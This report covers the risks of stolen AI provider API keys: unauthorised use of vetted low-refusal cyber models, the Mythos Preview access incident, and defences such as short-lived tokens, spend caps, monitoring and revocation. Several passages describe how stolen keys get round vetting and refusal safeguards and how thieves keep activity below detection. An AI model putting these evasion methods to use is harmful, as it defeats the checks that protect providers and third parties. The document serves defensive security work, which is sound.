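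Getting secrets from a customised model is less reliable than copying them from a database. A database returns the record a thief requests, whereas a model may return part of it, mix it with another or produce something plausible but false. This also makes the damage harder to assess. A company can often use its logs to list the customers affected by a copied database, but if someone has questioned its customised model, it has to read the answers and judge which contain real information.

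A customised model can be useful to an attacker even if it reveals none of its training data. The name tweet-rejector suggests a model that screened posts on Musk's social network. If so, a spammer with the key could have tested different wordings in private until the model accepted one. A thief could use a bank's fraud-detection model in the same way.

A second xAI key appeared on GitHub on 13 July 2025, in a program published by an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency. KrebsOnSecurity reported the next day that, according to Caturegli, the key gave access to at least 52 models. By then the code was gone from GitHub, but the key still worked. KrebsOnSecurity did not say how many of these models were closed to the public, so this leak is weaker evidence of access to private models than the one in the spring.

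### Files, conversations and batch results

With some keys, a thief can also read material that the account holder has stored with the provider. A program might upload a contract once and ask questions about it for a week, so its key must give access to the stored file. In batch processing, the provider keeps the finished answers until the customer's program collects them. A thief with the same key may be able to collect them before then, without any new computation.

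What someone can read with a key depends on the provider and the permissions the account holder chose. Anyone with one of the exposed Google Maps keys, for instance, could read files uploaded to Gemini, whereas reading a whole organisation's chats at OpenAI or Anthropic usually takes an administrator's key. A developer can check what a key exposes by trying to list files, open past conversations and download batch results with it.

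A provider may also keep prompts and answers for its own purposes, such as investigating abuse, without letting customers' keys retrieve them. Some customers arrange "zero data retention", which means the provider doesn't store them. OpenAI does not automatically include this arrangement when it approves a customer for less restricted security models. Retention matters because a security team's prompts may describe unfixed flaws in its employer's software. If a stolen key could retrieve those conversations, the thief would learn ways to break in.

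Losing stored files, chats or batch results is an ordinary data breach, like the thefts from Snowflake's customers. Stolen access to a customised model also puts its owner's data at risk, though the model is a less reliable source of that data than stored files are. Stolen access is unlike a data breach when the thief wants a model's help with a new task, because the harm may then have nothing to do with the account holder's data.

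### Models for vetted users

A company testing its own defences and a criminal may use identical words to ask for a program that exploits a known software flaw, so a provider that refuses all such requests gets in the way of legitimate security work. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that the risk depends on the user as well as the model. OpenAI therefore checks who its customers are and gives approved ones models that refuse less often.

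OpenAI calls its current programme Daybreak. Its lower tier, Daybreak Blue, relaxes the safeguards on some general models for defensive work. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security research, including writing attack programs. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often four versions responded to requests for advanced help, such as getting past a login check.

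| Model | Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue made little difference on this test because it removes the separate filters that screen requests, but the model's own training still leads it to refuse. A stolen Blue key would help an attacker more with milder requests. In an example from OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the standard service refused to write a demonstration attack for a published flaw, but the model wrote one under an earlier version of Blue access. When asked to run the attack against a live website, the model with that access offered defensive checks instead, while GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to run it.

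The 95 percent figure measures how willing the model was to respond, not whether its answers would work. The difference in skill is smaller and less consistent. GPT-5.6-Cyber outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working attacks, but Sol with Daybreak Blue did better on a harder test of the same kind under its standard limits. A stolen Red key would therefore mainly give the thief a model that refuses less often.

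Anthropic also limits some access to customers it has checked. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards*. Fable 5 passes cybersecurity questions to a weaker model. The difference wouldn't show up on a victim's bill, since Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the same starting prices as for Fable 5.2.

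### Why a stolen key defeats the vetting

A company that applies for Daybreak must prove that it is a real business, and OpenAI judges whether it is suitable. To use Daybreak Red, the company must also require employees to sign in through its central login system. Individuals can apply only for Daybreak Blue. They must verify their identity and register a physical security key, which OpenAI says protects the account even if someone steals the password.

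But a program that uses an API key doesn't sign in. For most Daybreak models, it needs a key from the approved project, the name of a model and sometimes a line in the request that turns on the reduced safeguards. OpenAI publishes the model names and that line, so the only secret is the key. Anyone who has the key gets the access OpenAI gave the vetted customer. OpenAI also monitors use and forbids customers to resell this access, but a ban on resale is unlikely to stop someone who has stolen a key.

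By default, OpenAI's API accepts requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses on an approved list. A thief who found the key on GitHub and tried it from home would fail, but an intruder already inside the customer's network might succeed, since the requests could come from an approved address.

Vetting can also fail even when no one steals a key. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had removed Daybreak Blue access from some individuals because of a fault in its verification process, and it asked some of them to reapply.

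As these programmes grow, more defenders can use the models, but credentials could also leak from more places. By April 2026 OpenAI was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. By early June, after two months of lobbying by organisations, Anthropic had given more than 200 companies and governments access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

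### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026 to a small group of companies, including Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before criminals had similar tools. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), from California's cybersecurity centre (Cal-CSIC), describes the model as restricted to secure partner and vendor environments.

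On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. They belonged to a private online chat group that collected information about unreleased models, according to The Next Web. One member worked for a contractor and had legitimate access to some of Anthropic's systems. The group guessed the model's web address from the way Anthropic named its other models. It had learned those names from data stolen from Mercor, which recruits people to evaluate AI models, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*.

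The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that it could use the model, but there is less evidence about how it did so. It reportedly avoided cybersecurity questions and asked for simple things such as websites, so that Anthropic would not notice. Anthropic told CBS News that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems and had found no breach beyond those systems.

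Anthropic later said that contractors had obtained an API key through a security flaw. They may have been the same people Bloomberg described, since both accounts involve contractors using Mythos Preview that month. But Bloomberg's account, as other outlets relayed it, describes a contractor's access and a guessed address, and does not mention a stolen key. Either way, Anthropic had carefully chosen which companies could use the model, but its systems accepted requests from people it had not approved.

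### Stolen signing keys

Software companies had a similar problem long before language models. They sign their programs with a secret key, and a separate organisation checks a company's identity before issuing a certificate that lets computers trust its signature. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, carried valid signatures made with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies. The identity checks had been correct, but the thieves could still sign malware that computers would trust. The industry now requires companies to keep these keys in special hardware, which makes them much harder to copy.

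Stealing access to a vetted model is more like stealing a signing key than like an ordinary data breach. The account holder may lose no records, and most of the harm may fall on people with no connection to the account. Unlike a signing key, though, a stolen Daybreak Red key also lets the thief ask the model for help writing the malware.

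## What limits the damage once a key has leaked?

An account holder can restrict in advance what a key can do, cap spending on it while it is active, and revoke it after a leak. Most of these controls protect the account holder's money and do much less to protect the provider or third parties. The table shows what three large providers described in their documentation between June and December 2026.

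| Control | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived access tokens for programs | Yes, from 1 minute to 24 hours | Yes | No equivalent in its guide to Gemini keys |
| Keys confined to one project | Yes, called a workspace | Yes | Yes |
| Restriction to chosen network addresses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spending limit that stops requests | Monthly, for an organisation or workspace | Monthly, for an organisation or project | Monthly, for a billing account or project |
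| Automatic blocking of leaked keys | Keys in public GitHub projects | Keys on the public internet or inside apps in app stores | Leaked keys that Google detects |

### Credentials that expire

A program that runs on a cloud machine can often use workload identity federation instead of a permanent key. The cloud company gives the program a signed statement of its identity, which the program sends to the model provider. The provider checks the signature, compares the statement with the account holder's rules, and returns a short-lived access token.

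Anthropic opened workload identity federation to all its API customers in June 2026, according to *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026). Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* states that the tokens last an hour unless the account holder chooses otherwise. OpenAI's tokens cannot renew themselves, according to its *Workload identity federation*, so a program has to present a valid statement of identity each time it needs a new one. A week-old token found in a log file is therefore no longer usable.

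Short-lived tokens don't limit the damage if the thief controls the machine rather than just a copied token, because the machine can keep requesting new ones. Also, if an old API key remains in a program's settings, Anthropic's software uses it and ignores the federation settings without any warning. A company could believe it had moved to one-hour tokens while its programs kept sending a permanent key.

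Amazon Bedrock has short-term keys that last up to 12 hours. AWS recommends these for live systems and long-term keys only for exploration. AWS (2025) also introduced controls that let administrators set a maximum lifetime for new long-term keys, or refuse every request made with a long-term key. OpenAI lets administrators set a maximum lifetime too, according to its *Best practices for API key safety*.

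### Keys that open less

Many companies use one key for everything. Anthropic's *Workspaces* describes how to divide an account so that a key for one workspace can't reach the files or batch results in another. Each workspace can also have its own spending and rate limits. OpenAI lets administrators list the models that a project may use, so a company that sorts its email with a cheap model can stop a thief from using the same key to run the most expensive one.

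Google Cloud's *Securing Your Gemini and Google API Keys* advises customers to create each key in a project that they use for nothing else. Doing so would have protected the owners of the Maps keys that began to work with Gemini, because nobody would have had a reason to turn on Gemini in a project used only for maps.

Restricting which network addresses can use a key is a strong defence where it is practical. With OpenAI's *IP allowlist*, the API rejects requests from unlisted addresses even if the key is valid. OpenAI recommends it for live systems whose requests come from fixed or well-defined addresses. It is awkward for developers who work from home and hotels, and it doesn't stop an intruder who sends requests from inside the company's own network.

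A company that doesn't use hosted models can switch them off, although intruders with broad permissions have switched them back on. An AWS administrator can also forbid anyone to create Bedrock keys while still allowing keys for other services, which works as long as the intruder can't change the rule. According to Help Net Security, Mandiant's first recommendation is to watch for changes to AI accounts and services. In a company that uses no AI, any such change is suspicious.

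### Keeping the key away from an agent

An agent can't reveal a key it never had. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* tests a vault built on this idea. The agent's code names the service it needs, and the vault adds the credential to the request at a point the code can't see. The researchers work for Corvic AI, which makes the vault.

On 27 September 2026 they ran two experiments inside the isolated environment where Corvic's customers run agent code. In one, the code could use a connection to GitHub, and in the other, a connection to FRED, a database of economic statistics. The code looked for credentials in its settings and in 12 files where programs often store them. It tried to obtain a cloud login from the machine running it. It also sent requests to unrelated websites, including three that repeat back whatever they receive, to test whether the vault would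 attach a credential to those requests too.

All 16 probes gave the result the researchers had specified in advance. GitHub accepted a request from code that held no key, which showed that the vault was working and that the other probes hadn't passed just because the code was offline. OpenAI's API refused a request from the same code because the request carried no credential.

The request to FRED failed because the vault put the credential in a part of the request where FRED doesn't check for it. Nothing leaked, and the researchers scored this fault separately from the security probes, but the same fault would leave a company with a connection that didn't work.

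Sixteen probes of one product can't show how often such a vault would fail. The researchers didn't test what happens when a website redirects a request, or when an attacker controls the service the credential is for. They also didn't test a working agent against a hostile web page, though they call that kind of test the most valuable next step.

A vault also leaves the agent free to misuse its access. The researchers gave each of eight threats a score out of 25, before and after adding the vault. The score for a key pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are judgements rather than measurements, but the reasoning behind them is sound. With a vault, METR's agent would have had no key to give the thief. The thief could still have used the exposed control panel to run the agent at METR's expense until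 somebody closed the panel.

### Limits that stop requests and limits that send email

A spending alert notifies the account holder when costs pass a set amount but doesn't stop requests. A hard limit makes further requests fail. OpenAI offers both (*Spend limits*), but the customer has to turn on enforcement of the hard limit.

OpenAI's customers have not always had that choice. In May 2024, the software developer Simon Willison welcomed a monthly cap on projects because OpenAI said it would reject requests above the limit (Willison, 2024). In the forum thread *Project limits not being respected*, a customer later reported that OpenAI's support staff had said project limits now only triggered notifications. By August 2026, OpenAI's documentation described hard limits again. A customer who relied on the 2024 description could have had only an alert for part of the intervening period.

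In *Should all users have hard spending caps?*, another customer describes how a former developer used 108 million tokens through one of the company's keys. The company normally spent about $200 a month, but OpenAI allowed it to spend $200,000. The company could set a budget that triggered notifications, but not a hard limit. The customer noticed the theft only because the account had bought credit twice in less than a day instead of about once a month.

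Prepaid credit also limits the damage. Since March 2026, Google has required some new Gemini customers to pay in advance, with a maximum of $5,000 in credit. When the credit runs out, every key on the billing account stops working. Automatic top-ups remove this protection unless the customer sets a monthly maximum for them.

Hard spending limits act late because billing systems take time to add up charges. In *Unexpected €54k billing spike in 13 hours*, zanbezi reported a bill that grew by about €69 a minute. Someone replied in the thread that Google now cuts off its smallest paying customers at $250 a month, with a delay of about ten minutes. At zanbezi's rate, spending would pass $250 in roughly four minutes, and the delay would add almost €700. The customer would lose several times the limit, but less than 2 percent of the original bill.

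A thief who uses up a monthly limit on the 2nd of the month can leave the company's own programs without service for weeks. Daily limits would do less harm, but the three companies' API limits are monthly. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes a gateway that can cap each developer's spending by the day, but the cap only covers requests that pass through the gateway, so it wouldn't stop someone who stole the provider key behind it.

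Rate limits act sooner, because the provider counts tokens as it handles them. Suppose a company limits one workspace to 30,000 input tokens and 6,000 output tokens a minute. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, a thief using all of it would spend 48 cents a minute, or $230 in eight hours, not counting cached input. It is hard to choose a limit low enough to restrain a thief but high enough for the company's busiest day. Providers' own limits are a weak substitute because they can rise with spending. Google automatically moves customers to higher tiers as they spend more, and OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* describes the same practice at OpenAI.

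### Telling a thief from a busy customer

Monitoring software can look for an unusual number of requests, a model the customer has never used, or requests from a new country. Giving each program its own key makes such changes easier to see. A jump of 10,000 requests may go unnoticed in a large company's total but stand out on a key normally used for 50 a day.

But legitimate use can also jump suddenly. Anthropic asks customers to start scheduled and bulk jobs slowly, because a sudden start can trigger its limits on rapid growth. It exempts batch processing from those limits, and even customers on the lowest standard tier can put 100,000 requests into one batch. A company might legitimately submit a year's worth of customer letters on a Sunday night. The time of day is also a weaker sign of theft now, because an agent may work on a program until morning while its owner sleeps. METR missed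 the theft for weeks partly because it was used to huge experiments.

False alarms are a serious problem when thefts are rare. If a provider has a million active keys and thieves are using 100 of them, an alarm that catches 90 of the thefts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other keys would flag about 10,000 honest customers' keys. Fewer than one in 100 flagged keys would be stolen. Blocking every flagged key would shut down thousands of working businesses to stop 90 thefts. Sending an email instead is safer for those businesses, but the real victims may be asleep when it arrives.

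Thieves also try to make their activity look normal. One group in Google's report tested the keys it found with requests too small to set off the victims' alerts. Another attacker registered a web domain that resembled the name of one of the victim's internal machines, and used it to route the company's AI access to a resale service.

A thief who spreads calls over many stolen keys takes less from each victim. The thief who sent half a million calls in eight hours was easy to notice, at least afterwards. Spread over 500 stolen keys, the same traffic would come to about two calls a minute on each, and each victim would lose about $2,000. A large company might not question that charge for a month. The provider is more likely than any of the victims to notice the theft, because it can see the same pattern on hundreds of accounts.

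The content of the requests would often show whether someone else is using a key, but the provider may not have kept it. If a dental insurer's account is suddenly used to look for ways into other companies' computers, somebody else is probably using it. According to Reco's *OpenAI API Security*, a guide from a security company, OpenAI may keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days to look for abuse, except for customers with zero data retention. If such a customer reports a suspicious bill a week later, OpenAI can check records of how much the key was used but can't read what the thief asked.

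### Revocation

Providers now revoke some leaked keys before the owner knows about the leak. Since August 2024, GitHub has searched public projects for Anthropic keys and sent any it found to Anthropic (GitHub, 2024). Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices* says the company automatically deactivates these keys and emails the owner. OpenAI immediately disables any key it detects on the public internet or inside an app in an app store. Google promises to quickly block leaked Gemini keys of its newer type.

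This works well for keys in public code, which are the easiest to find. It would not have helped OpenCode's customers, because the intruders took their keys from a private system and had no reason to publish them. In such cases, someone has to discover the break-in first. Infosecurity Magazine reported that after the breach, the security company Safeguard advised customers to replace every key that might have been exposed, even those with no sign of misuse, and then try the old keys to make sure the providers rejected them.

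Google's checklist says to create a new key and install it everywhere before disabling the old one, so that a live service keeps running. The thief can use the old key in the meantime, and at the rate of the November theft, an hour's delay would cost about $125,000. Revoking the key at once would stop the thief, but also every program that depends on it. A company that keeps a separate key for each program has fewer programs to fix after a leak, and one that has practised replacing keys can do it faster.

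Deleting the key may not end an intruder's access or stop the charges. Some intruders in Google's report created extra accounts so they could return, and disguised one as an internal tool for reducing bills. Stolen sessions also have to be ended separately. OpenAI warns that turning on a second login step doesn't end existing logins, and that logging out every device can take 30 minutes. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* mentions a developer whose bill grew by $200 in the 20 minutes after they deleted every key. Late billing for earlier requests could explain the increase, but the developer couldn't have been sure of that at the time.

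### Refunds

Account holders have no general right to a refund. OpenAI offers to investigate unauthorised charges and refund them "if applicable" (*Unauthorized ChatGPT or API Credit Purchase Charges*). A victim can also dispute the charge with a bank, but OpenAI won't pay a separate refund while the dispute is open or after the bank has returned the money (*Unrecognized ChatGPT or API credit purchase charges*). Google refunds prepaid accounts only when a customer changes billing plan, so a victim who paid in advance would need Google to make an exception.

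### A key that leaks at midnight

Suppose a key leaks at midnight, a thief starts using it immediately, and the owner revokes it at 8 a.m. The loss depends on how fast the thief spends. The November thief spent about $125,000 an hour, while the thief who stole from METR spent about $1,200 an hour. The last column of the table shows what would happen at the slower rate if nobody noticed for three weeks, as happened at METR.

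| Protection | Fast theft, 8 hours | Slow theft, 8 hours | Slow theft, 3 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000,000 | $9,600 | about $600,000 |
| $500 daily cap | $500 | $500 | $10,500 |
| One-hour credential that the thief can't renew | $125,000 | $1,200 | $1,200 |

These figures are based on a cap that acts immediately and resets at midnight each day, and a credential that was new when it leaked. If the cap acted ten minutes late, the fast thief would take about $21,000 more. A credential that leaked halfway through its one-hour lifetime would cost half as much.

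The cap saves far more money against a fast thief, who would reach the $500 limit in about 15 seconds. The one-hour credential works better against a theft that nobody notices, because it expires on its own. An account holder can use both, which limits even the fast thief to $500. Bedrock's 12-hour keys would not help in this example, because a key issued at midnight would still work at breakfast.

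The thief keeps whatever they obtained with the key before it stopped working. At the prices assumed earlier for distillation, $500 buys about 14,000 short answers or 2,500 answers to longer coding tasks. That is enough for a small training set, unless the provider had made the answers less useful for training. The thief can also copy any files the key could read, which takes only minutes. If the key also gave access to a private model's storage, eight hours could be long enough to copy its weights.

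A leaked key can seriously harm third parties even when the bill is small. A thief might run up a four-cent charge generating a convincing fake message from a bank, then send it to 10,000 people while the key's owner is asleep. Four cents is too little to trigger a spending cap. Revoking the key in the morning would not recall the messages, and a refund from the provider would go to the key's owner, not to the people who were deceived.
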